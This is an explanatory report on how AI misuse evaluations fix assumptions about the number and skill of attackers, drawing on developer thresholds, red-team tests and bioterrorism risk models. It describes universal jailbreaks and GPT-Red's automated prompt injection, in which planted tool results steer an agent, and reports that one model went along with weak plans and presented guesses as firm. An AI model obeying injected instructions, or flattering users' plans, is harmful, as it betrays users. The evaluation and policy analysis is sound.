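# Fixed assumptions about the number and skill of attackers in AI misuse evaluations

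## What a misuse evaluation assumes about attackers

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system could help people cause serious harm, or whether the protections around it prevent that. AI developers and government institutes run many of these tests before a model's release, and they concentrate on cyberattacks and on attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which protections.

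Evaluators cannot test a model with the people who will later try to misuse it, so they work from a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and with what result. The people or groups in it are called threat actors, or attackers for short. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, says that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

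Evaluators tend to treat the number of attackers, their attempts or their capability as a constant that neither time nor the AI system changes. This fixed-threat assumption often goes unstated. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that people who assess models before release routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or specify them inconsistently.

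### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Misuse evaluations come in two kinds. In a capability test, evaluators measure what the model could contribute to an attack. In a safeguard test, they check whether an attacker could get that help despite the model's protections.

In a capability test, evaluators try to get the best possible performance from the model by rewording requests, attaching software tools or training the model further on the task. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers often test cyber capabilities before adding any protections, after adding them, and again close to release.

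The cheapest capability tests are sets of questions and tasks that a program scores. Trials with people cost far more. In these trials, evaluators give two groups the same task, let only one group use the AI system, and compare how they do. The difference estimates uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, from having access to the AI system. The group without AI still has other resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets the baseline at what an adversary could achieve with ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums.

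Much of the concern about uplift centres on novices, attackers with little or no specialist training. Each evaluation sets its own limits on a novice's education, time and money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Safeguards are measures that stop or deter misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, ban suspicious accounts and check users' identities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards stop someone who already has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop threat actors from gaining access to the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other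 measures effective over time.

Developers test safeguards with red teams, which are people or programs that act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red teams also look for dangerous abilities in capability tests. The most serious weakness a red team can find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across nearly all requests in a harmful domain. Clymer and colleagues add that the method must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, and that the answers must match what unrestricted access would give. Finding such a method may take great skill, but using it takes almost none, so one expert's discovery can change what many novices are able to do.

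According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using conventional tools such as web search. A red team may therefore show that a model will produce dangerous text without showing whether anyone could do more harm with that text than without it.

Both kinds of test involve an assumed attacker. In a trial with people, the participants play the attacker. In an automated test, the evaluators' effort to draw out the model's abilities stands in for the attacker's effort. In its guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to allow for the gap if a real attacker could put in more. For safeguard tests, it also calls on developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team falls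 short, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into pieces.

None of these adjustments concerns the number of attackers. A test produces a score, a success rate or the number of hours a red team needed to get past the safeguards, and the result would be the same whether ten or ten thousand people were about to attack.

### From a test result to expected harm

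The number of attackers comes in when analysts turn a test result into an estimate of risk. The basic calculation multiplies four quantities:

*expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

Expected harm is an average, usually per year, in units such as deaths or dollars. An attempt is a sustained effort by one attacker to cause the harm, and whoever builds the risk model decides what counts as one. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice has spent more than two weeks on it. A looser rule would give more attempts and a lower chance of success for each, so estimates from two risk models can look contradictory when only their definitions of an attempt differ.

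Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this four-part form. They separate the number of attackers from the attempts per attacker because AI could affect the two differently. It could give more people a reason to attack, and it could let each of them work faster. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine the two into the number of attacks per year, calculate the product for each route to harm, and add up the results. They use this structure for both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

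In a hypothetical case, a developer believes that 30 people a year will attempt a certain attack with the help of its AI assistant, and that each will try twice. The developer estimates from testing that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success would do $500 million of damage. Expected harm is 30 × 2 × 0.001 × $500 million, or $30 million a year. If the number of attackers rises to 300 but the model, its safeguards and the attackers' skill stay the same, a repeat of the test will again find a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, even though expected harm has risen to $300 million a year.

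To find the uplift in expected harm, the analyst calculates the product with and without the AI system, then subtracts the second from the first. If the chance of success without the assistant were 4 in 10,000, the original 30 attackers would do $12 million of expected damage anyway, and the assistant would add $18 million.

In principle, AI can change any of the four factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks and estimates how AI changes each factor. The estimates came from human experts for one model and from language models in the role of experts for the other eight. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the most important in every model. The estimates are judgements with wide uncertainty, and the researchers recommend against basing decisions on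 the exact numbers. But if they are even roughly right, an evaluator who measures only the chance of success misses part of the uplift.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who say that an evaluation fixes the attacker can mean three different things, and the remedies differ.

Fixed assumptions may treat the threat as constant over time. For example, a developer might estimate 30 attackers on the day of release and still use that number two years later. The AI Security Institute warns that safeguards strong enough at release may not stay strong enough as new jailbreaks develop, and Clymer and colleagues add that the safeguards' effectiveness can change as the pool of adversaries grows. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model actually poses in use, partly because attackers keep learning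 after release.

"Fixed" can also mean that a single typical attacker stands for a varied population, as when a trial with university students represents everyone from hobbyists to trained microbiologists. In the invented case, an average chance of success of 1 in 1,000 across 30 attackers could mean that each person has that chance, or that 29 have no chance and one has a chance of 3 in 100. Expected harm is the same in both cases if everyone tries twice, but an evaluator who tested a typical member of the second group would record a chance of zero. If the capable person also tries more often than the others, or does more damage when successful, multiplying the averages underestimates expected harm.

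*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls one version of this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", meaning the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the population the deployed system reaches. According to the paper, the harms that evaluators miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in settings outside the West. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related problem but does not resolve it. Uplift includes both a little help for many novices and a great deal of help for one actor capable of a large-scale attack, and developers have not yet settled how to define either.

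The last meaning of "fixed" is that the AI system itself does not affect the threat. A developer might keep using the number of would-be bioterrorists from the years before chatbots, even though its model makes an attack look feasible to more people. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists an increase in the number of participants as one way models can add to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues partly account for this by asking experts to estimate the number of attackers at each level of AI capability. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the overall chance of success, and they concede that more people would be expected to try as that chance rises.

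How much of the expected damage the invented developer's assistant is responsible for depends on whether the 270 additional attackers would have attacked without it. If they would have, the 300 attackers would do $120 million of expected damage without the assistant, and the assistant adds $180 million. If they attack only because the assistant exists, expected damage without it stays at $12 million, and the assistant adds $288 million. In both cases, the test result is 1 in 1,000 and the total expected damage is $300 million.

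An evaluator can drop one of these simplifications and keep the rest. For example, a developer could revise its count of attackers every month but still assume that the growth is unrelated to its own product.

### Why evaluators fix the attacker at all

Misuse evaluations fix their assumptions about attackers partly for practical reasons. A trial needs participants with a particular educational background, and a red team needs a deadline, a budget and a goal. Even a well-funded developer will struggle to make these realistic. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that imitating one faithfully can be too dangerous or unethical, for example if it meant making a volatile substance or harming real people.

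Whatever attacker the evaluators assume, a successful attack supports a broader conclusion than a failed one. If a red team with modest skills gets through, attackers with at least those skills and resources probably can too. If it fails, the developer learns something about attackers of that strength but little about stronger ones. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that, in general, existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

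Evaluators also assume a fixed number and skill of attackers because they know so little about real ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues found too few reports of AI-related incidents to support solid quantitative analysis, and the existing reports may not apply well to newer models. They suggest that biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk so far. For most other quantities they turn to expert judgement, but this does not remove the uncertainty. When nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for the companion study of cyberattacks, their figures for the effect of AI on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their figures for probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1. With so little evidence, it is tempting to use a constant, but hard to defend it as more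 than a placeholder.

The best argument for a fixed opponent is that it makes models comparable. If a new model does worse than an old one against a red team, the developer can attribute the difference to the model only if the red team's skill, time and tools stayed the same. The Frontier Model Forum describes a lack of standardization in capture-the-flag exercises, where an AI agent has to solve set hacking challenges. Developers equip their agents with different prompts and tools, which makes their results difficult to compare. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar problem with the capability levels at which companies promise extra protections. These levels differ so much, and rest so often on private tests, that outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has reached one.

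A fixed attacker helps with comparison only if other people know how it is defined. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the attacker before the test begins, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before they see their data. Anterola and colleagues do something similar in their cyber calculations. They state that they let AI raise the volume of attacks and, on some routes, the chance of success, but hold the harm per successful attack constant, so a reader who doubts that constant can change it and redo the calculation.

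These are good reasons to keep assumptions about attackers fixed during a test, but they don't justify keeping the same assumptions for the years the model is in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a bad guess by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing access. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, copy and modify it, so the developer has no such remedy if there are ten times as many attackers as it assumed.

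## How developers and institutes describe the attacker

A developer can correct a wrong assumption about attackers only if someone wrote it down. An adversary specification is the part of a threat model that records these assumptions. A complete one would cover the attackers' motive, education, money, time, access to the model and knowledge of its safeguards, as well as how many attackers there are. All of these affect expected harm. Education and knowledge of the safeguards mostly affect the chance of success, money and time limit how often someone can try, and motive affects both how many people attack and how much damage they aim for.

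The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires and which attacker intentions they are considering. Developers should also state how capable the attackers are, on a scale from novices to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups that can stay hidden in a network for months. The Forum does not list the number of attackers among the things to state. It recommends updating these descriptions as new reports of misuse come in.

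Government bodies ask for similar things, as in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's comparison of red teams with threat actors. The UK AI Security Institute wants developers to state which threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to match a realistic misuser's ability to draw out what a model can do. They must also name the threat actors that their security measures are meant to keep out. Most of this guidance concerns how strong attackers are, and very little concerns how many there are.

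### Anthropic's novice

The AI developer Anthropic has published unusually detailed descriptions of the attackers it worries about. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), defines two levels of model ability related to chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, at which the company plans stronger protections. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background.

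OpenAI made a similar distinction between novices and experts in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats. It can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

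The CB-1 definition covers education but sets no budget or deadline, unlike the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, whose novice has less than $30,000. Part of the reason is secrecy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, omits the details of the company's threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. That is a good reason to withhold information about particular weapons and methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a budget or a rough headcount, which would be of little use to an attacker.

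Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) expects that a non-expert would take months to make a biological weapon and would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore gives priority to universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the answers intact, because a jailbreak that works only briefly would not help a novice complete such a long project.

The same assumption supports Anthropic's case that its safeguards are good enough. The company had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A novice who needs help every week would then keep getting stuck, but one who needs only a single good session could wait for a day when a jailbreak is available, get a detailed plan and carry it out alone. Anthropic says it cannot take a confident view on this possibility and would have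 less confidence in its safeguards if short sessions turned out to be enough. It still expects the safeguards to help in that case, because its classifiers also try to block brief requests and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the February report that it is hard to infer from strong test results how much a model would help a real attacker on a project lasting months. The first reason it gives is uncertainty about threat actors' characteristics and skill levels. It adds that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and that its tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, whereas the attacker in the company's threat model works for months and has to carry the plan out.

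The February report is most specific about access. Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, although it redacts one of them. It considers the most likely attacker to be someone who uses a jailbreak found through an ordinary web search. Others discover a jailbreak themselves, buy one on the black market, steal the model, or misuse an account that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers. Anthropic puts the number of exempted users at up to 10,000 at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, plus an open-ended number of people with US security clearances. Such a list can still leave people out, as in the case reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

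### The rewriting of CB-2

CB-2 concerns new weapons, and Anthropic has changed its description of the attacker more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By February 2026, the attacker was a moderately resourced group, such as a team with expert backing, and the feared damage was far greater than that of COVID-19. The Next Web reports that the question was then whether a model could "significantly help" such threat actors.

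On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced that question with a narrower one. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. It would have to enable a well-resourced team to design, test, produce and spread a new agent without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

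According to the footnotes to Anthropic's policy, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help from other companies' newer models does not raise it. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19, a lower threshold than the earlier "far beyond".

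The old and new wordings cover different effects of AI. Suppose that a few hundred people in the world can lead the development of a new pathogen, and that nearly all of them would refuse to help a terrorist group. A determined group with money and competent scientists would still be stuck without one of these specialists. A model that can replace the specialist removes that obstacle for every such group at once, so the number of capable attackers could jump. The new CB-2 is aimed at this jump. The old wording also covered a model that only made an existing expert team faster or more likely to succeed.

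Anthropic said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now covers only substitution for scarce expertise and excludes other ways a model could help. His objection has force, because a weapons programme that already employs a specialist is among the attackers most likely to succeed, and the new wording does not cover a model that doubles such a programme's speed.

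The change already matters for at least one model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to the old definition of crossing the threshold, but the old definition also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not mention the scale of harm in that sentence.

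The change in wording affected protections less than it might suggest, because Anthropic put wider restrictions on biology research with Mythos 5 anyway. It is a bigger problem for outsiders who want to follow the trend. The question for CB-2 changed in May 2026, so comparing a "no" from before then with a "no" from after cannot show whether the risk has changed.

### Testing Claude Mythos 5.1 against CB-2

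Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 show how much a result can depend on the description of the attacker. In the system card, the report it publishes with each new model, Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether the model passes the CB-1 threshold but treats the model as if it does. It concludes that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold.

Most of the evidence for the CB-2 finding comes from people who worked with the model. Specialists developed attack scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

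Another exercise came closer to testing whether a model can substitute for specialist expertise. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

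That seems to be limited evidence for substitution, because there were only five teams and the task was defensive. A specialist in plant disease is also not necessarily one of the few hundred people CB-2 is about, so a generalist matching such a specialist doesn't show that the model can replace a world-leading expert.

Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misreported the literature, and presented guesses as firm estimates. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. The finding therefore depends on how many of the model's errors the assumed team can correct without help. If recent PhDs from top programmes can spot a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten, the weakness delays them, but if only a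 world-leading specialist would notice, the team still needs to recruit one. The policy's one-line description of the team is not detailed enough to show which case applies.

Most participants used an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The company suspects that this version had worse judgement than the released one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. It also accepts that timed tests may miss some of the risk.

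Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test, in which people and models analyse measurements of RNA sequences and try to design better ones, understated the model's ability. Human participants had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (small chunks of text). The reviewers priced those tokens at about $50 and estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources.

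Mythos 5.1 still beat at least three-quarters of the human participants on this test. But $50 is a strange budget for testing what a team with millions of dollars could do. The reviewers also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, even though it had given outside groups access to a similar version to study other risks. When a finding depends this heavily on expert judgement, a second panel that has seen the unpublished evidence would be more useful than another automated score.

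### Attackers in cybersecurity thresholds

The thresholds for cyberattacks vary more between companies. The table below lists Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons alongside several for cyberattacks taken from a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum.

| Threshold | Attacker's skill | Attacker's resources | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background | Not stated | Known chemical or biological weapon |
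| Anthropic, CB-2 | Recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Millions of dollars | New chemical or biological weapon |
| Amazon, cyber | Moderate, such as undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not stated | Finding and exploiting new, high-value software flaws |
| Microsoft, cyber "High" | Low to medium | Not stated | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, cyber "Critical" | Low, or expert | "Well-resourced" for the expert | Major software flaws for the low-skilled; hardened targets for the expert |
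| OpenAI, cyber "High" | Not stated | Not stated | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Not stated | Not stated | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add severe expected harm |

Amazon and Microsoft describe a person and ask what the model adds to that person's abilities. OpenAI and Meta describe a target and ask whether the model can break into it. Google DeepMind describes an amount of harm. Leaving the person out makes sense when the model carries out most of the attack, because the user's skill then matters less. It also makes the threshold easier to test, because evaluators can build a well-protected network more easily than they can reproduce a typical criminal's skills. However,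 a successful break-in in the laboratory does not show who would attempt one in the real world.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, names the quantity that matters in its definition but leaves the assumptions about the number of attackers and attempts to whatever supporting analysis it does.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' frameworks mainly cover low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's "Critical" level is an exception. The Forum suggests that skilled groups may gain less from AI at first, but even a small gain for a group that can already break into a power grid could matter more than a large gain for an unskilled attacker.

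*Threat Models* (2024), by the security company Irregular, uses a table to sort human attackers into five levels: people with no technical skills, technical people who are not security experts, niche experts such as cybercrime groups, cybersecurity experts, and states. A sixth row covers an AI model that acts on its own. The columns show what AI could add in each row by improving expertise, increasing scale, or creating tools that other people can use. A cybercrime group, for example, might use better expertise to break into hardened targets, and greater scale to send personalised scam emails to many more people.

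The columns roughly match the factors in expected harm. Better expertise raises the chance of success or the damage done. Greater scale allows more attempts per attacker. A tool that one expert builds and others use can raise the number of attackers. For people with little or no expertise, Irregular also lists the danger that a model gives them the idea of a cyberattack. Few specifications allow for people who would become attackers only because of the AI system. Irregular's matrix shows where to look for growth, but not how large it would be, because Irregular does not say how many people belong in each row.

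### Whether attackers would use the model

Even a precise description of an attacker's skill doesn't show whether that person would choose to use AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that cyber evaluations leave this question out. In a standard risk assessment, analysts identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and work out the consequences. A test of hacking ability identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate, because frequency also depends on how attackers behave.

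They name four things that would lead attackers to adopt an AI tool. It could cut the cost of what they already do, let them attack many more targets at once, require less skill, or help them get past defences. Criminals who want money will care most about cost, and inexperienced opportunists about ease of use. An evaluator could add these motives to a specification without knowing how many attackers there are.

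Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent scam emails cheaply, so many people expected phishing to surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The two researchers found no sign of a surge in the FBI's complaint figures for 2023. An industry group's count of phishing attacks fell sharply that year, after a service that gave away web domains shut down. This suggests that attackers lacked cheap domains rather than good prose. The researchers also cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, testing whether AI can write convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

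They make a persuasive criticism of method, but their case is less reassuring about risk. Their phishing data end in 2024, and they accept that attackers may just be adopting AI gradually. Better models can also change the factors they list, for example by automating the parts of an attack that used to hold criminals back. An evaluator who ignores adoption will overestimate harm while attackers have little use for a model, and can badly underestimate the growth in harm once the model becomes worth using.

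Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their framework on AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions. The models complied with most requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage. The rating is a judgement about demand, which a test score alone would not give, but it is not an estimate of how many people would use the assistants or how often.

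### An attacker written as a list of permissions

Automated red teaming requires a different description of the attacker, because a program can't be described by its education or criminal motive. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The model's main technique is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys them. The attacker here is usually a third party, and the victim is the agent's user.

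The researchers define this attacker by what it may change, see and ask:

- **Change:** It may alter one result that a tool returns to the agent, such as a single search result, or a small set of unprotected files. It may not touch privileged files, such as the user's own standing instructions to the agent.
- **See:** It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is going to replace.
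- **Ask:** It may try out attacks on the target model a limited number of times. Sometimes it then sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text.

The researchers also give the attacker a goal, such as stealing simulated private data or deleting a directory. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns no reward for it during training. Without these checks, GPT-Red could learn to cheat by changing things no real attacker could reach.

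This list of permissions is much more exact than "a low-skilled actor". Another laboratory could give its own red-teaming program the same permissions and compare results. The list also makes unrealistic assumptions easy to spot. An outsider who plants text on a web page will rarely see the target's internal probabilities, so GPT-Red has information that many real attackers lack. But it also has less freedom, since a real attacker might plant text in several places at once.

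If an evaluation sets too low a limit on attempts, it understates the advantage of a patient and adaptive attacker. Wallace and colleagues compared a program that made independent attempts with one that learned from each response. With the same number of attempts, the one that learned succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the limit rose.

### What the missing headcount decides

None of the specifications above gives the number of attackers. The "hundreds" in CB-2 are the specialists a model might replace, and the policy does not estimate how many teams would want to replace them. Anthropic named the number of potential threat actors as an uncertainty in its threat models in a 2025 report, and listed it as something to monitor in a February 2026 report. Neither report gives a starting figure for measuring change.

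A rough idea of the number of attackers has nevertheless influenced a security decision. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security measures to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who turns against the company. It reasoned that the forerunner of CB-1 involved "large numbers of users" with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. It also reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much.

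The argument makes sense if the danger comes from many novices, each with a tiny chance of success. It does not apply to CB-2, where a single capable team with one stolen copy of the model could cause a catastrophe. For models at that level, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that can withstand well-resourced attackers, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

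## Counting potential attackers

Developers rarely publish an estimate of how many people might attack, but outside researchers have tried to make one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a hypothetical trial result to estimate a number of deaths. In the example, AI help enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, asks how much more likely an epidemic would then be.

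The estimate covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Here, an epidemic means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out larger groups, state programmes and weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

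The model multiplies six quantities:

*expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × deaths per epidemic*

This is a longer version of the four-part calculation of expected harm. Multiplying the number of people with the means by the radicalization rate gives the number of attackers per year. Laboratory success, operational success and escalation together make up the chance of success. The calculation has no separate factor for attempts per attacker because repeated attempts count towards laboratory success.

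### Who has the education and the money

Righetti sorts potential attackers into people with a PhD in wet-lab (hands-on) biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

Righetti's estimate for PhDs starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that US universities award each year. Working-age PhDs could come from up to 45 graduating years, but older cohorts were smaller and some of their skills are out of date, so Righetti counts the equivalent of 16 years of graduates. About 60% of these people could pay for the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000. The world has roughly 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. Multiplying 2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 gives about 87,000, which Righetti rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

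The same method gives 20 million STEM graduates, based on about 435,000 American degrees a year, and 200 million others. Righetti's 90% credible intervals, each with an estimated 90% chance of containing the true value, are 40,000 to 400,000 PhDs, 10 to 40 million STEM graduates and 100 to 400 million others.

Even these figures depend on debatable choices. Among the experts and forecasters who reviewed the model, one objected to leaving out people over 65, and another asked why an attacker could not take out a loan. But official statistics support much of the calculation, while most of the later steps lack that support.

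### Who could make and release a virus

Laboratory success is the chance that someone with the right equipment and no police interference could produce a known virus about as complex as influenza. Righetti found no public trial of how well non-experts do this work, and the experts interviewed for the study disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, others that most novices could manage with online resources.

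The chance also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti uses past terrorist plots and a survey to estimate that the number of people still working halves each time the length of the effort doubles. About a third of those who put in one month would reach three months, 16% would reach six and 8% would reach a year. As a sanity check, Righetti compares this with how quickly people abandon diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

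Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few people would keep trying for at least six months, but those who did would account for about 85% of the expected successes. An AI system that helped only the most patient novices would therefore add little. To have a large effect, it would have to help people succeed before they gave up.

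Righetti estimates a 20% chance of laboratory success for PhDs (with an interval of 5% to 50%) and 1% for STEM graduates (0.1% to 4%). For everyone else, the estimate is 0.05% in one table and 0.1% in others. STEM graduates outnumber PhDs by more than 100 to one, but the STEM graduates who could make the virus outnumber the PhDs who could by only about seven to one.

Operational success includes steps that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti compares this with other crimes that take planning. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to get hold of biological agents succeeded. In a study of 23 sophisticated heists, only five failed.

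People who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable and determined than average, so they should be more likely to succeed at the remaining steps than their group as a whole. Righetti raises the estimates to allow for this but does not model the correlation.

### Who would try

Radicalization is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 per million for others. The intervals for the first two groups run from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate.

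Hardly any direct evidence exists, so the study uses events that might be about as rare. Historical cases of people seeking biological or similar weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year, while plots to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate closer to 0.1. Righetti gives the survey less weight because some answers were implausibly high, including two that implied one person in a thousand would try.

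Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use ricin, at least 30 times the recorded rate. Police may keep foiled plots quiet, and nobody records plans that people abandon. Intelligence agencies may have better figures, but outside researchers cannot check them.

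The remaining factors concern what happens after a release. Righetti gives the virus a 20% chance (10% to 40%) of causing an epidemic and assumes, based on past natural epidemics, that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people (100,000 to 10 million).

### What AI help changes

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a three-month trial with 100 STEM graduates, it raises the share who can make the virus by 10 percentage points compared with a group limited to the internet and 2023-era AI. In the second, STEM graduates use it to write attack plans that security experts rate 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier study.

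The table shows the values in the study's summary, with an arrow wherever AI help changes them. For every group, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

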